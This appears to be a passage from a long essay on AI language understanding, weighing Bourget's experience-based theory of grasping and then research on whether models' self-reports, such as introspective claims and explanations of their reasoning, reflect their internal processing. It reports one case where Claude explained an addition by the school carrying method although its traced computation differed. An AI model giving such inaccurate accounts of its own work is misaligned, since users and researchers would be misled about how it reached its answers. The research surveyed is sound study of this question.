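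Another of Bourget's examples shows that a vivid experience can be inaccurate. The Sun's volume is about 1,300,000 times the Earth's, which is hard to take in until someone compares the two to a basketball and an apple seed. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth (the cube root of 1,300,000), so beside a basketball 24 centimetres across, the Earth should be only about 2 millimetres across. Apple seeds are several times longer than that. Anyone who relies on this picture will seriously underestimate the difference in size, and they won't be able to detect the error from the experience itself. Bourget allows that what we experience here is vaguer than the exact ratio, but then a person who knows only the number will answer most questions about the difference better.

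In 2015 Bourget thought that grasping at a given moment only seems to come in degrees, but in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* he revises his theory to allow for partial grasp. People grasp a proposition more completely the more of its parts they experience, and the more closely what they experience matches those parts. He calls a thought "graspy" to the extent that it is grounded in experience in this way, and "empty" if it isn't. He also thinks people can experience something as a person, an object, a danger or a cause, but not as an iPhone, a virus or a contract. As a rough guide, he suggests that people can experience the kinds of thing their prehistoric ancestors often needed to think about.

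By that guide, human readers do not fully grasp the Mara story either. They can probably experience a woman, a fire, and something the fire destroys. It is more doubtful that they can experience an iron stove or a letter, since a letter depends on writing and on sending messages. A reader's thought that Tom burned a letter would then be partly empty, even though the reader could answer any ordinary question about it.

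Bourget's theory therefore separates grasping from competence in both directions. Tara, a twelve-year-old in one of his examples, reasons well about the Sun's volume before she sees a scale drawing of it, but does not fully grasp it. Sue, a philosophy student, can define a technical term but cannot tell whether a complicated claim containing it is true. After years of training, she can hold the whole structure of the claim in mind at once and see that the claim is true. Bourget thinks she does this consciously, by talking herself through the steps. He admits that we can imagine the same processing without consciousness, but considers this irrelevant because he wants to explain what happens in people. This is the case that matters for a language model, because a model that went through Sue's steps without any experience would reach her answer but, on Bourget's theory, would not have grasped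 the claim.

In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney endorses Bourget's arguments against the inferential theory but explains the experience differently. On this account, people grasp something when they match what they are thinking about with what their experience presents. Jane would have to match her long-held belief about smoking with what she saw happen to her colleague.

### Feeling that one understands

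People often feel they understand a text when they don't, which is an obvious problem with using experience as the criterion of understanding. In a 1982 study, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein gave people texts that contained a contradiction, asked them to look for contradictions, and had them rate how well they had understood. Many readers missed the contradiction and still gave themselves high ratings, even though the conflicting sentences were next to each other. In a comparable version of the Mara story, one sentence would say that the letter burned to ash and the next that Mara took it out of the drawer and read it.

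Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants rated their understanding on a seven-point scale, wrote out step by step how some of the devices worked, and then rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the devices had revealed gaps in what they knew. The effect was much weaker for facts, procedures and the plots of films, so the feeling of understanding may be less misleading about stories than about machines.

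Chen and colleagues also note that the sense of understanding is not a reliable guide to actual understanding, which they say challenges at least one kind of experience as a basis for understanding. Bourget has a good reply, which is that his theory concerns a different experience from the feeling that one understands. On his view, to grasp that the letter burned is to experience the letter's burning. The feeling people have when something suddenly makes sense is a mixture of simpler feelings such as relief and excitement, and they can have it when they have grasped nothing. The readers who missed the contradiction could have had this feeling without grasping what they read.

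This reply protects the theory but makes it hard to apply. In the 2015 paper, Bourget suggests that most experiences of this kind go unnoticed, because noticing and reporting them takes effort. If so, the experience people do notice can mislead them about whether they understand, and they may not notice the one that matters. To find out whether someone has grasped the Mara story, we would still have to ask them questions about it.

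Having experiences is also different from experiencing a meaning. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose but does not understand the text. Proving that a language model was conscious would therefore not prove that it had understood a text. The example does not count against Strawson or Bourget, because the copier experiences the shapes but not their meaning.

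Krzanowski thinks that understanding requires commitment to what one represents, sensitivity to error and responsiveness to reasons. He denies that current language models meet these conditions, partly because he thinks they lack "any representation of meaning". This claim is hard to reconcile with the experiments on Othello-GPT, in which changing the model's representation of the board led it to choose moves legal only on the altered board. He could reply that such representations still do not commit the model to anything.

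### Experience as a way of learning

Chen and colleagues describe an intermediate position. A girl whose mother tells her that she does not yet know what love is may have to fall in love to find out, because people may be able to build an internal model of love only by experiencing it. Her understanding would still consist in the model, not the experience that produced it.

Their other example is grief. To understand a grieving person, we plausibly have to put ourselves in that person's place, which takes an experience of what grief is like. On the intermediate position, a widow could understand a friend's grief because her own loss had taught her how grief comes and goes and which remarks make it worse, and she could use this knowledge even on a day when she felt nothing. Bourget would accept that she has a standing grasp of grief as long as she could still call up something of the feeling.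 If she lost that ability but kept everything she had learned, he would say she had lost at least part of her grasp, while on the intermediate position her understanding would be intact.

If experience matters only because people learn from it, an AI system may be able to learn the same things in another way. A language model's training text includes a great deal written by people who were in love or in mourning. If researchers found that a model represented grief much as the widow does and used that representation when it gave advice, that would suggest either that people's descriptions can replace the experience or, less plausibly, that the model had felt grief. On Bourget's theory, the same finding would not settle whether the model understood grief, because the theory requires the experience itself.

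### What stays undecided about the Mara story

Chen and colleagues point out that there is no widely accepted account of subjective experience or of how to measure it. Suppose an AI system answers every question about Mara correctly, including those about the phone call and the steel plate, and experiments show that it uses a situation model to do so. Nobody would know whether the system has any experiences. That would leave its comprehension undecided only on accounts of understanding that require experience.

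| Account | Is the model's comprehension undecided? |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | No. The answers settle it. |
| Weight of evidence | No. It depends on whether the model combined the clues correctly. |
| A situation model that plays the right role | No. The tests and experiments settle it, as far as they go. |
| Contact with the world | Not because of experience, unless the account says that contact has to be felt. |
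| Liberalism about fluent comprehension | No. The view describes what comprehension is like for people and does not say that it requires experience. |
| Experience as a way of learning | Only for parts of the story that people can learn about in no other way. |
| Krzanowski's conditions | Yes, until someone shows whether the model is committed to what it represents. Evidence of experience would not be enough. |
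| Bourget's theory | Yes. The model may have grasped the story or may have only empty thoughts about it. |

The answer can also differ between parts of the story. If experience matters only as a way of learning, the doubt does not apply to where the letter was, what the fire did to it, or what Mara believed. It might apply to how she felt when she saw the empty drawer. The story doesn't mention her feelings, but a reader who has lost something irreplaceable will probably think of them.

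For someone who accepts Bourget's theory, the doubt covers everything in the story, but it need not change any prediction about what the model will write. If Tom asks the model how to tell Mara what he has done, a supporter of the functional account and a supporter of Bourget could expect the same tactful advice and agree on which activations produced it. They would still disagree about whether the model needed to experience anything to grasp why the news would hurt her.

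## Whether a model's words about its own understanding describe what happened

Someone who wants to know whether a friend has followed the Mara story can ask her what went on in her mind as she read it. A language model will also answer that question. It might write that "a query resolved" when it reached the stove, or that "the meaning accumulated" with each clause. These sentences are *self-reports*, statements that a model makes about its own states or processing. They resemble two of the accounts of understanding, but they are evidence about which account is right only if the words depend on what happened inside the model as it processed the story.

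### Three possible sources of the words

A model's description of how it understood a text may come from the way people talk about reading. Novels, reviews and school essays describe how a meaning sinks in, builds up or falls into place, and a model trained on them can produce similar phrases about any text. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that training data contain many demonstrations of introspection, which give a model "a playbook" for behaving like someone who introspects, whether or not it does.

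The words a model uses about its own understanding could also come from engineers' writing. The training text includes papers and tutorials on language models that describe attention as queries matching keys and the residual stream as a running sum. Programmers also write that a database query or a web address "resolves". A model trained to describe itself as a language model can apply these terms to itself, much as someone who has read about dopamine may use it to explain a good mood.

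The third possibility is that the model has some access to its own states, and that this access influences what it writes.

| Source | How it could lead to "a query resolved" | What would change the words |
|---|---|---|
| Human talk about reading | People write that a question resolved itself as they read on | A prompt that calls for a different style |
| Engineers' terms | Technical texts describe attention as a kind of lookup | Training on text without those terms |
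| Access to its own states | Something in the model registers a successful match | A change in that state while the text stays the same |

People learn the word "headache" from others, but a person who says she has a headache is still reporting something about herself. Similarly, a model's internal state might determine whether it reports understanding a text, while its training text supplies the wording. Finding the same wording in the training text would therefore not prove that the report is unrelated to the model's state.

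### Why an accurate description can be uninformative

A model could write "a query resolved" and "the meaning accumulated" after getting the Mara story completely wrong. In the technical sense, the first is roughly true of the story, a recipe and a page of random letters, since attention computes queries for any text. The second is also true of any text if it only means that each layer added a vector to the residual stream, which is one of several things that talk of accumulated weight can mean.

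Suppose a patient walks into bright sunlight and says that his pupils have narrowed. He is right, but he knows it from a biology lesson and can't feel it happen, so he would have said the same if eye drops had kept his pupils wide. Lindsey gives a comparable example of a model that says it is a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. The model is right because developers trained it to say this, and it did not have to inspect its own architecture.

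A model's report can vary with its internal state without depending on that state. Suppose a model reads a hundred stories and reports difficulty with exactly those pronouns for which its activations represent two possible referents. A linguist could probably pick out the same pronouns just by reading the stories, so the text might cause both the activations and the report without the activations affecting the report. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this kind of problem *causal bypass* and addresses it by training models on examples in which researchers have changed the internal signal directly, so that other clues no longer give the right answer.

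### How Claude added 36 and 59

The clearest mismatch between a model's processing and its description of it comes from the study in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately. It uses two parallel paths, one approximate and one exact. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 produce an estimate of about 92. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 gives the last digit, 5, like an entry in a memorised addition table. If the estimate is correct to within five, the sum is between 87 and 97, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

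When asked how it had found the answer, the model said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Children learn this method at school, and it gives the right answer, but nothing in the paths the researchers traced corresponds to carrying a 1. Nothing in training required the model's explanation to match its method. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and learned to add through whatever changes to its parameters made its answers more accurate.

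The description is partly right, since the last digits, 6 and 9, do have a separate role in the calculation. The model may also have treated the question as a request to justify the answer. A teacher who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 might explain it as 7 × 7 plus another 7. But she would probably admit, if asked, that she had remembered it, whereas the model presented the school method as what it had done. The researchers also traced the paths with a substitute model, which could have missed something, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. The example shows that a correct and fluent explanation can describe a different process from the one that produced the answer, but one example cannot show how often this happens.

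The same could happen with Mara's letter. If someone asks a model why it answered that the letter had burned, it might reply that a lit stove burns paper. This is a good reason, and the model may have used it. But it would probably have given the same reason if it had instead relied on a memorised story about another letter in another stove.

### Confabulation in people

People also explain their behaviour in ways that don't match its causes. In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position had influenced them. Psychologists call this *confabulation*, an explanation that sounds sincere but isn't based on the process it explains.

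Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation rely on common beliefs about why someone would make such a choice. If so, an outsider who shares those beliefs could give the same explanation without knowing anything about the shopper's mind. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) mentions a similar finding about memory. People who judge how well they have memorised something may rely on how familiar it seems, without any access to the memory itself. Readers can have a similar false sense of understanding a text.

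Models may have some access to their own states even if, like people, they can be wrong about the causes of their behavior. Shoppers who were wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings presumably still knew which pair they had chosen and that they were thinking about stockings. A model might be wrong about how it added two numbers but right about which concepts were active. Researchers can test this more directly in models than in people because they can change a model's activations and see whether its report changes too.

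### Lindsey's criteria and experiments

Lindsey proposes four criteria that a self-report must meet to demonstrate *introspective awareness*. The table applies them to a model that has read that Tom "put it in the stove and lit it" and reports that it was unsure what the second "it" referred to.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the report about "it" could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true. | The activations clearly favoured the stove all along. |
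| Grounding | The description depends causally on the state it describes. | The model would report the same uncertainty if researchers removed it from the activations. |
| Internality | This influence does not pass through the model's own output. | The model has already written "the letter, or perhaps the stove" and infers its uncertainty from those words. |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in this state, and does not just turn the state into words. | Two candidates make two words likely, but nothing in the model represents its uncertainty. |

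To test grounding, Lindsey used *concept injection*. For each of 50 words, he recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector that represented the concept. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations as it answered. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, and then identify the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written about bread can infer from its own words that the thought was injected.

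Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best and succeeded about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives these results for variations of the test on Opus 4.1:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| No injection | No false reports in 100 trials |
| A random vector, at four times the usual strength | The model noticed something in 9 of 100 trials |
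| A prompt that let the model name any concept if it detected no injection | Detection in 18% of 50 trials |
| "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with no mention of injected thoughts | 2 of 50 trials suggested introspective awareness |

The third test addresses the suspicion that the vector merely pushed the model to mention the concept, and that claiming to detect a thought gave it a way to do so. In this version, the model could mention the concept whether or not it claimed to detect a thought, and the detection rate was about the same. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not answer yes more often. The last test suggests that the original result depends heavily on a prompt that prepares the model for injected thoughts.

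In another experiment, closer to ordinary conversation, the researchers showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the reply themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally replied that it was an accident. If they had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the reply, it more often claimed that it had meant to say it. Injecting the concept after the reply had no similar effect, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations. But the model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, so the same answer can contain both a grounded claim and a confabulated one.

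Lindsey emphasises that the models still usually fail. He also accepts that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, and that models don't encounter injected thoughts in ordinary use. The two best models are from 2025, and success rates may differ for the models that have replaced them.

### What an outsider could work out

Singh and colleagues argue that such results do not establish introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. The task must require *privileged access*, meaning that nobody could solve it from the input alone. The model must also use a representation of another of its representations, not just that other representation itself. They call this second-order computation.

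Singh and colleagues first re-examined a method that Ji-An and colleagues introduced in 2025. In that method, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. The sentences described actions such as telling a crying baby "I love you" or "I hate you". Success seemed to require the model to observe its own activations. But when Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's initial vectors, before any layer had processed them, the classifiers matched or beat the model's accuracy. When the team changed the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the more common label.

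A 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had a similar problem. The researchers gave models prompts that contradicted a fact they had learned, such as the claim that the capital of France is Rome. The models then had to predict which of three categories described how strongly their activations favoured each answer. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier that received only the starting vectors for the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no information about the conflict. For Llama 3 70B, the classifier scored 50% and 55% on the two versions of the task, while the model scored 46% and 54%. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier scored 57% and 50%, while the model scored 48% and 42%.

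Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues object that an injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model could succeed merely by detecting that something is odd. To separate the two possibilities, they added trials without an injection, in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But when the models could answer only that there was an injection or that nothing was unusual, both often reported an injection on the new trials too.

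The researchers then added the option of reporting that the prompt had been manipulated. Llama scored near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version of the task after largely succeeding at the simpler one. The researchers had no access to Claude Opus 4.1's activations and so could not test it, which means it might have distinguished the two kinds of influence. They conclude only that success at the simpler task doesn't show that models can introspect, which leaves open whether they can.

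Singh and colleagues' second condition is harder to test. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of its activations exceeds a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the right state, but the program would not represent the alteration as a fact about itself. This is a reasonable objection to using the word "awareness". It matters less to someone who wants to use the reports to measure a model's internal state, since a thermometer is useful without representing itself.

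### Models' knowledge of their own language

The test of privileged access that comes closest to reading concerns grammar. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. If a model has privileged access to its knowledge of language, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match other models' probabilities. The answers did not, so the models seem to have judged the sentences as any competent outsider would.

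This result means that when a model judges a sentence to be confusing, we may learn something about the sentence without learning anything special about how that model processed it. The judgements could still be accurate. Two careful proofreaders may agree about which sentences are wrong, though neither can observe how the other's brain responds.

A similar dispute concerns *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains, Song and colleagues then found that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting. Anyone reading a wild sentence could guess that the temperature was high. The model's apparent self-knowledge failed Lindsey's criterion of internality because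 it came from what the model had written.

Binder and colleagues obtained a more favourable result. They trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. This suggests that the first model had information the second lacked. But the first model could have worked out what it would do and then described the result, just as someone can predict that she would choose the soup by imagining reading the menu, without learning why she likes soup.

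*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes from such mixed results that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Mechanisms behind accurate reports

Several studies from 2026 examine how an internal change leads to a report. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or at none, and asked the model where the injection was, if there was one. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own words as a clue. On average, Qwen3 4B found the right position in 54% of trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%, compared with 10% for guessing. These rates are for concepts the researchers selected because the models located them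 well. False alarm rates also varied widely. With digits in shuffled order as labels, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads, the separate units within a layer that perform attention. The *gate heads* influence whether the model reports a change. One or two *router heads* in a later layer help select which position it reports. The researchers tested this by combining activations from two runs with injections at different positions. The model usually named the position from the run that supplied the router heads' output. When they replaced the gate heads' output with its value from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still supplied a position.

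Zou and colleagues hold that a model that detects a change inside itself has introspective access to it if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, so they reject the idea that detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection. Their experiments support the claim that the report depends on an internal process with separable steps. But the gate heads could work much like the program with a threshold, so the experiments don't show whether anything in the model represents the change as a change to its own states.

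In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examined how hard such a task is. They gave models nine short sentences, added a vector to the activations for one sentence, and asked the models which one had been altered. Guessing would score 11.1%. They also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activations at the last token. The table gives results for OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers have published versions from many stages of training.

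| Stage | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the information was easy to read from the activations, but the model's answers did not reflect it. The probe scored 37.2% even before training, when the parameters were random, so the network's architecture carries traces of the change forward without any learning. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed at this task without a general ability to inspect its own processing. They chose the settings in the table after looking at a wider range. The released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they made the change in layer 6 instead of layer 0.

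In other cases, a model's activations contain information that the model doesn't report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, a classifier could detect it where the model formed its answer, and the model could be trained to name it without error. Without that training, the model almost never reported the state more often than in comparable trials without the injection, and the largest increase was 2.2 percentage points.

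More encouraging evidence concerns preferences that models acquire in training. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices for 100 imaginary customers. The researchers gave each customer random preferences, such as a strong dislike of high ceilings when choosing a flat, but the training examples contained only the choices. They then asked the models, in separate conversations, how much each feature mattered. The correlations between the preferences the models reported and those their choices revealed were 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match. Without this training, the same models scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result. After further training on accurate reports about other customers, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

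Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. Training on the choices might also have taught the models a separate set of facts about the customers, which the reports then drew on. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence that choices and reports have a common cause. They compared two stages in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model:

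| Measure | Earlier stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Match between choices and intended preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Match between reports and choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately, though nobody had trained it to describe them. The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models on new customers, starting one model in each pair from the earlier stage and the other from the later one. For every model, they estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. These contributions were more alike in models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38, while in the others the choices relied most on layer 49. Data like these could distinguish a grounded report from a lucky one, but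 so far they cover only artificial preferences in a few models.

### Dadfar's study of "loop"

None of these experiments tests whether the words a model picks to describe its own processing are accurate. *When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) claims that some are. Dadfar asked models to make 1,000 numbered observations of what happened inside them as they processed the question "what are you?", and to invent words for what they found. The models wrote about loops, surges, shimmers and mirrors. Dadfar then checked whether these words corresponded to measurements of the models' activations.

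The main result comes from 50 runs of Llama 3.1 70B. In each run, Dadfar counted words such as "loop", "recursive" and "circular", and calculated the *lag-1 autocorrelation* of the activations in one layer:

autocorrelation = corr(‖hₜ‖, ‖hₜ₋₁‖)

Here ‖hₜ‖ is the length of the activation vector at token t, so the measure is high when long vectors tend to follow long ones and short vectors tend to follow short ones. Runs with more "loop" words tended to have higher autocorrelation (r = 0.44, p = 0.002). In 25 texts about subjects such as roller coasters and knitting, the correlation between the two was only 0.05, although the model used nearly nine times as many "loop" words per text. Dadfar concludes that the words track the model's processing only when the model is examining itself.

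The correlation of 0.44 in the self-examination runs comes from only 50 runs, and a standard approximation gives it a 95% confidence interval from about 0.18 to 0.64. For the 25 texts on other subjects, the interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.44, so these texts do not rule out a correlation as large as the one in the self-examination runs. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.10, which is weak evidence that they differ. Dadfar notes that only correlations of 0.53 or more could be reliably detected with the smaller set, but treats its result as a clear absence of correlation.

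Dadfar also had many pairs of words and measurements to choose from, since the five groups of words and six measurements defined for Llama make 30 possible pairs. If all 30 were tested, the strict Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value from 0.002 to about 0.06, which is borderline. Dadfar corrected for only nine tests across two models, arguing that the pairs followed from the meanings of the words, but did not register them before the study. The nine also exclude two pairs that Dadfar considered and rejected.

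The most plausible rival explanation is repetitive output. A model that has to produce 1,000 numbered observations can start writing almost the same line again and again. Similar lines would probably produce similar rhythms in the activations, and the model may well write "loop" or "recursive" more often, either because the word is part of the repeated line or because the model can read what it has written. The word would then describe the text, and the report would fail the criterion of internality.

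One of Dadfar's own checks supports this explanation. The word "pull", which is the prompt's name for an observation, correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as "loop". Dadfar says that "pull" tracks the dynamics of the output by design, but "loop" might do the same. The texts about roller coasters don't rule this out because they were ordinary descriptions, not lists of 1,000 observations. A better comparison would be 1,000 numbered observations about knitting. Dadfar ran a similar exercise about a forest at dawn, but only checked which words appeared and didn't measure activations.

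The results for a second model, Qwen 2.5 32B, are harder to attribute to chance. Its use of "mirror" words correlated at 0.62 with slow oscillations in the activations, and at 0.60 after correcting for length. In texts about other subjects, the correlation was −0.09. But the Qwen result concerns a different word and a different measurement, so it does not replicate the finding about "loop". It also does not explain the difference between numbered lists and ordinary texts.

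The prompt strongly affects what models write in such exercises. In earlier runs with three commercial models, Dadfar asked for one final word. With a neutral prompt, all 34 final words suggested experience, such as "wondering" or "unfolding". When Dadfar told the models that they were only processing text and had no inner life, 91% of 37 final words were mechanical, such as "process". A model's choice between "the meaning unfolded" and "a query resolved" may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt.

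### Which reports about reading deserve belief

A model's statement that the letter burned, or that Mara did not know about it, is a claim about the story. Readers can check it against the text, whether or not the model has any access to its own states. Much of what looks like a self-report is also a claim about the text. If a model writes that it found "lit it" ambiguous, the useful part is that the phrase is ambiguous, which anyone can confirm.

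The evidence partly supports models' reports that something unusual has affected their activations at a particular place, at least for some models in experiments. It gives weaker support to reports of which concept was active, since the best models in Lindsey's experiments succeeded only about one time in five. Models can also report, with moderate accuracy, preferences they acquired in training. A model trained to give more importance to characters' motives than to physical clues might therefore be able to report that tendency when asked about the Mara story, though nobody appears to have tested this.

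Reports of how the model reached a conclusion deserve much less trust. A model that writes "I first worked out where the letter was, and then what Mara believed" gives the steps a teacher would give, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. No experiments support treating phrases like "a query resolved" or "the meaning accumulated" as a model's observations of its own processing. They may be true in the technical sense, but we know that from studying the architecture, and the model's report adds no further evidence.

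Researchers could test a more specific claim by finding the activations that determine whether a model takes the second "it" to be the letter or the stove, and changing them while leaving the story as it is. They would then ask the model which reading it had adopted. If the answer changed with the activations, the report would be grounded. To satisfy the criterion of internality, they would have to ask before the model had written anything about what Tom lit, because otherwise it could infer the answer from its own words. They would also need to ask the model what the sentence most likely means. If that answer changed in the same way, the model might be interpreting the sentence again with the altered activations, which would not require it to represent anything about its earlier reading.

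Training might make such reports more reliable. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, argues that ordinary training never gives a model feedback about its internal states, so it has no opportunity to learn to report them correctly. Geiping trained models on questions with checkable answers, such as how uncertain the model's prediction was at a particular word, or which alternative to the next word it had rated most likely. The models learned to answer several kinds of these questions without losing other abilities. A model trained like this could report that, after "opened the", it had given "door" a higher probability than "drawer", and anyone with access to its probabilities could check the report.

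## How much of a model's processing words can carry

A model that has learned to report its own probabilities can report them exactly, because they are numbers. Most of what happens inside a model as it reads the Mara story has no such simple form. Even if the model had full access to its activations and reported them sincerely, it would have to translate them into English, which people developed to talk about letters, stoves and each other. English might lack the right words, or the closest ones might leave out a great deal.

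### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that we need new words because people and machines divide up the world differently. In their view, some concepts belong only to people, some belong only to machines, and those that seem shared will probably turn out to differ on closer inspection. One of their examples is work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. The concepts were unfamiliar to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title, but the grandmasters were able to learn them.

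Using an existing word for a machine's concept suggests that the concept is the same as the human one. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a separate name, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. By the same reasoning, when a model reports having "understood" the Mara story, the word suggests that the same thing happened in the model as happens in a human reader.

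Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary English might replace a new word, but they think it would be too cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This argument shows that English may be an awkward language for describing a model, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title. They also accept that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it.

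To make such words, they added a new token to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma model and trained only that token's starting vector. The rest of the model stayed the same, so it behaved as before on prompts without the new word. One word conveyed the human idea of variety. Without it, when repeatedly asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target within 100 guesses. Random guessing would have a 69% chance within ten. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

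The researchers trained another word to convey Gemma's concept of a good response to people. They had Gemma score several of its own responses to each instruction, then trained the word to produce responses like the best-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when they asked for one that was "extremely" good, and refused on safety grounds when they asked for one that was "extremely not" good. Refusals were often the responses it scored lowest. The average scores were 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" good and 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The difference was modest partly because Gemma gives most responses a 4. The researchers still had to read the responses to find out what the word meant.

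In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word that made a small Gemma model answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for ten synonyms. Some seemed odd but possible, such as "no" and "absence", but the model also gave "lack", which the researchers thought less related to the word's meaning. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects the model's behaviour in a way people would not expect. The experiment was informal, but it reveals a further difficulty with self-reports. A model could use an English word that does correspond to something in its processing, and readers would still misunderstand it because they know only the human meaning.

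### From an activation to a list of words

Researchers can also look for words in a model's activations without asking the model to describe anything. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this with a method they call the *Jacobian lens*, which they applied mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works in four steps:

1. Take the residual-stream vector at one position in one layer, and calculate how a tiny change to each of its entries would alter the final layer's vectors, both at that position and at later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. If the vectors had only two entries, and raising the first by 0.1 raised the final entries by 0.2 and 0.1, the table's first column would contain 2 and 1.
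2. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts. This gives one table, J, for each layer.
3. Multiply an activation by J, then turn the result into a score for every token, as the model itself does after its last layer.
4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

In symbols, for an activation h in layer l:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t (for t′ at or after t)

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

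Here t and t′ are token positions, "norm" is the usual rescaling, and W is the matrix that converts a final vector into token scores. The list contains the words that an activation like this one tends to make the model produce, now or later. The effect of an activation in a single text depends on how that text continues, but averaging over 1,000 prompts mostly cancels out this variation. The older logit lens leaves out J, which makes its lists less reliable in earlier layers.

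The words in the list often name something the model uses. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though that word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the part of the activations corresponding to "spider" for the part corresponding to "ant", and Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated middle step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time.

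Experiments on lookup left open whether a model infers what happened to Mara's letter before anyone asks. The lens could help answer this. If "burned" or "ash" appeared near the top of the list at "lit it", that would suggest the model had already inferred that the letter burned.

### The part of an activation that words can reach

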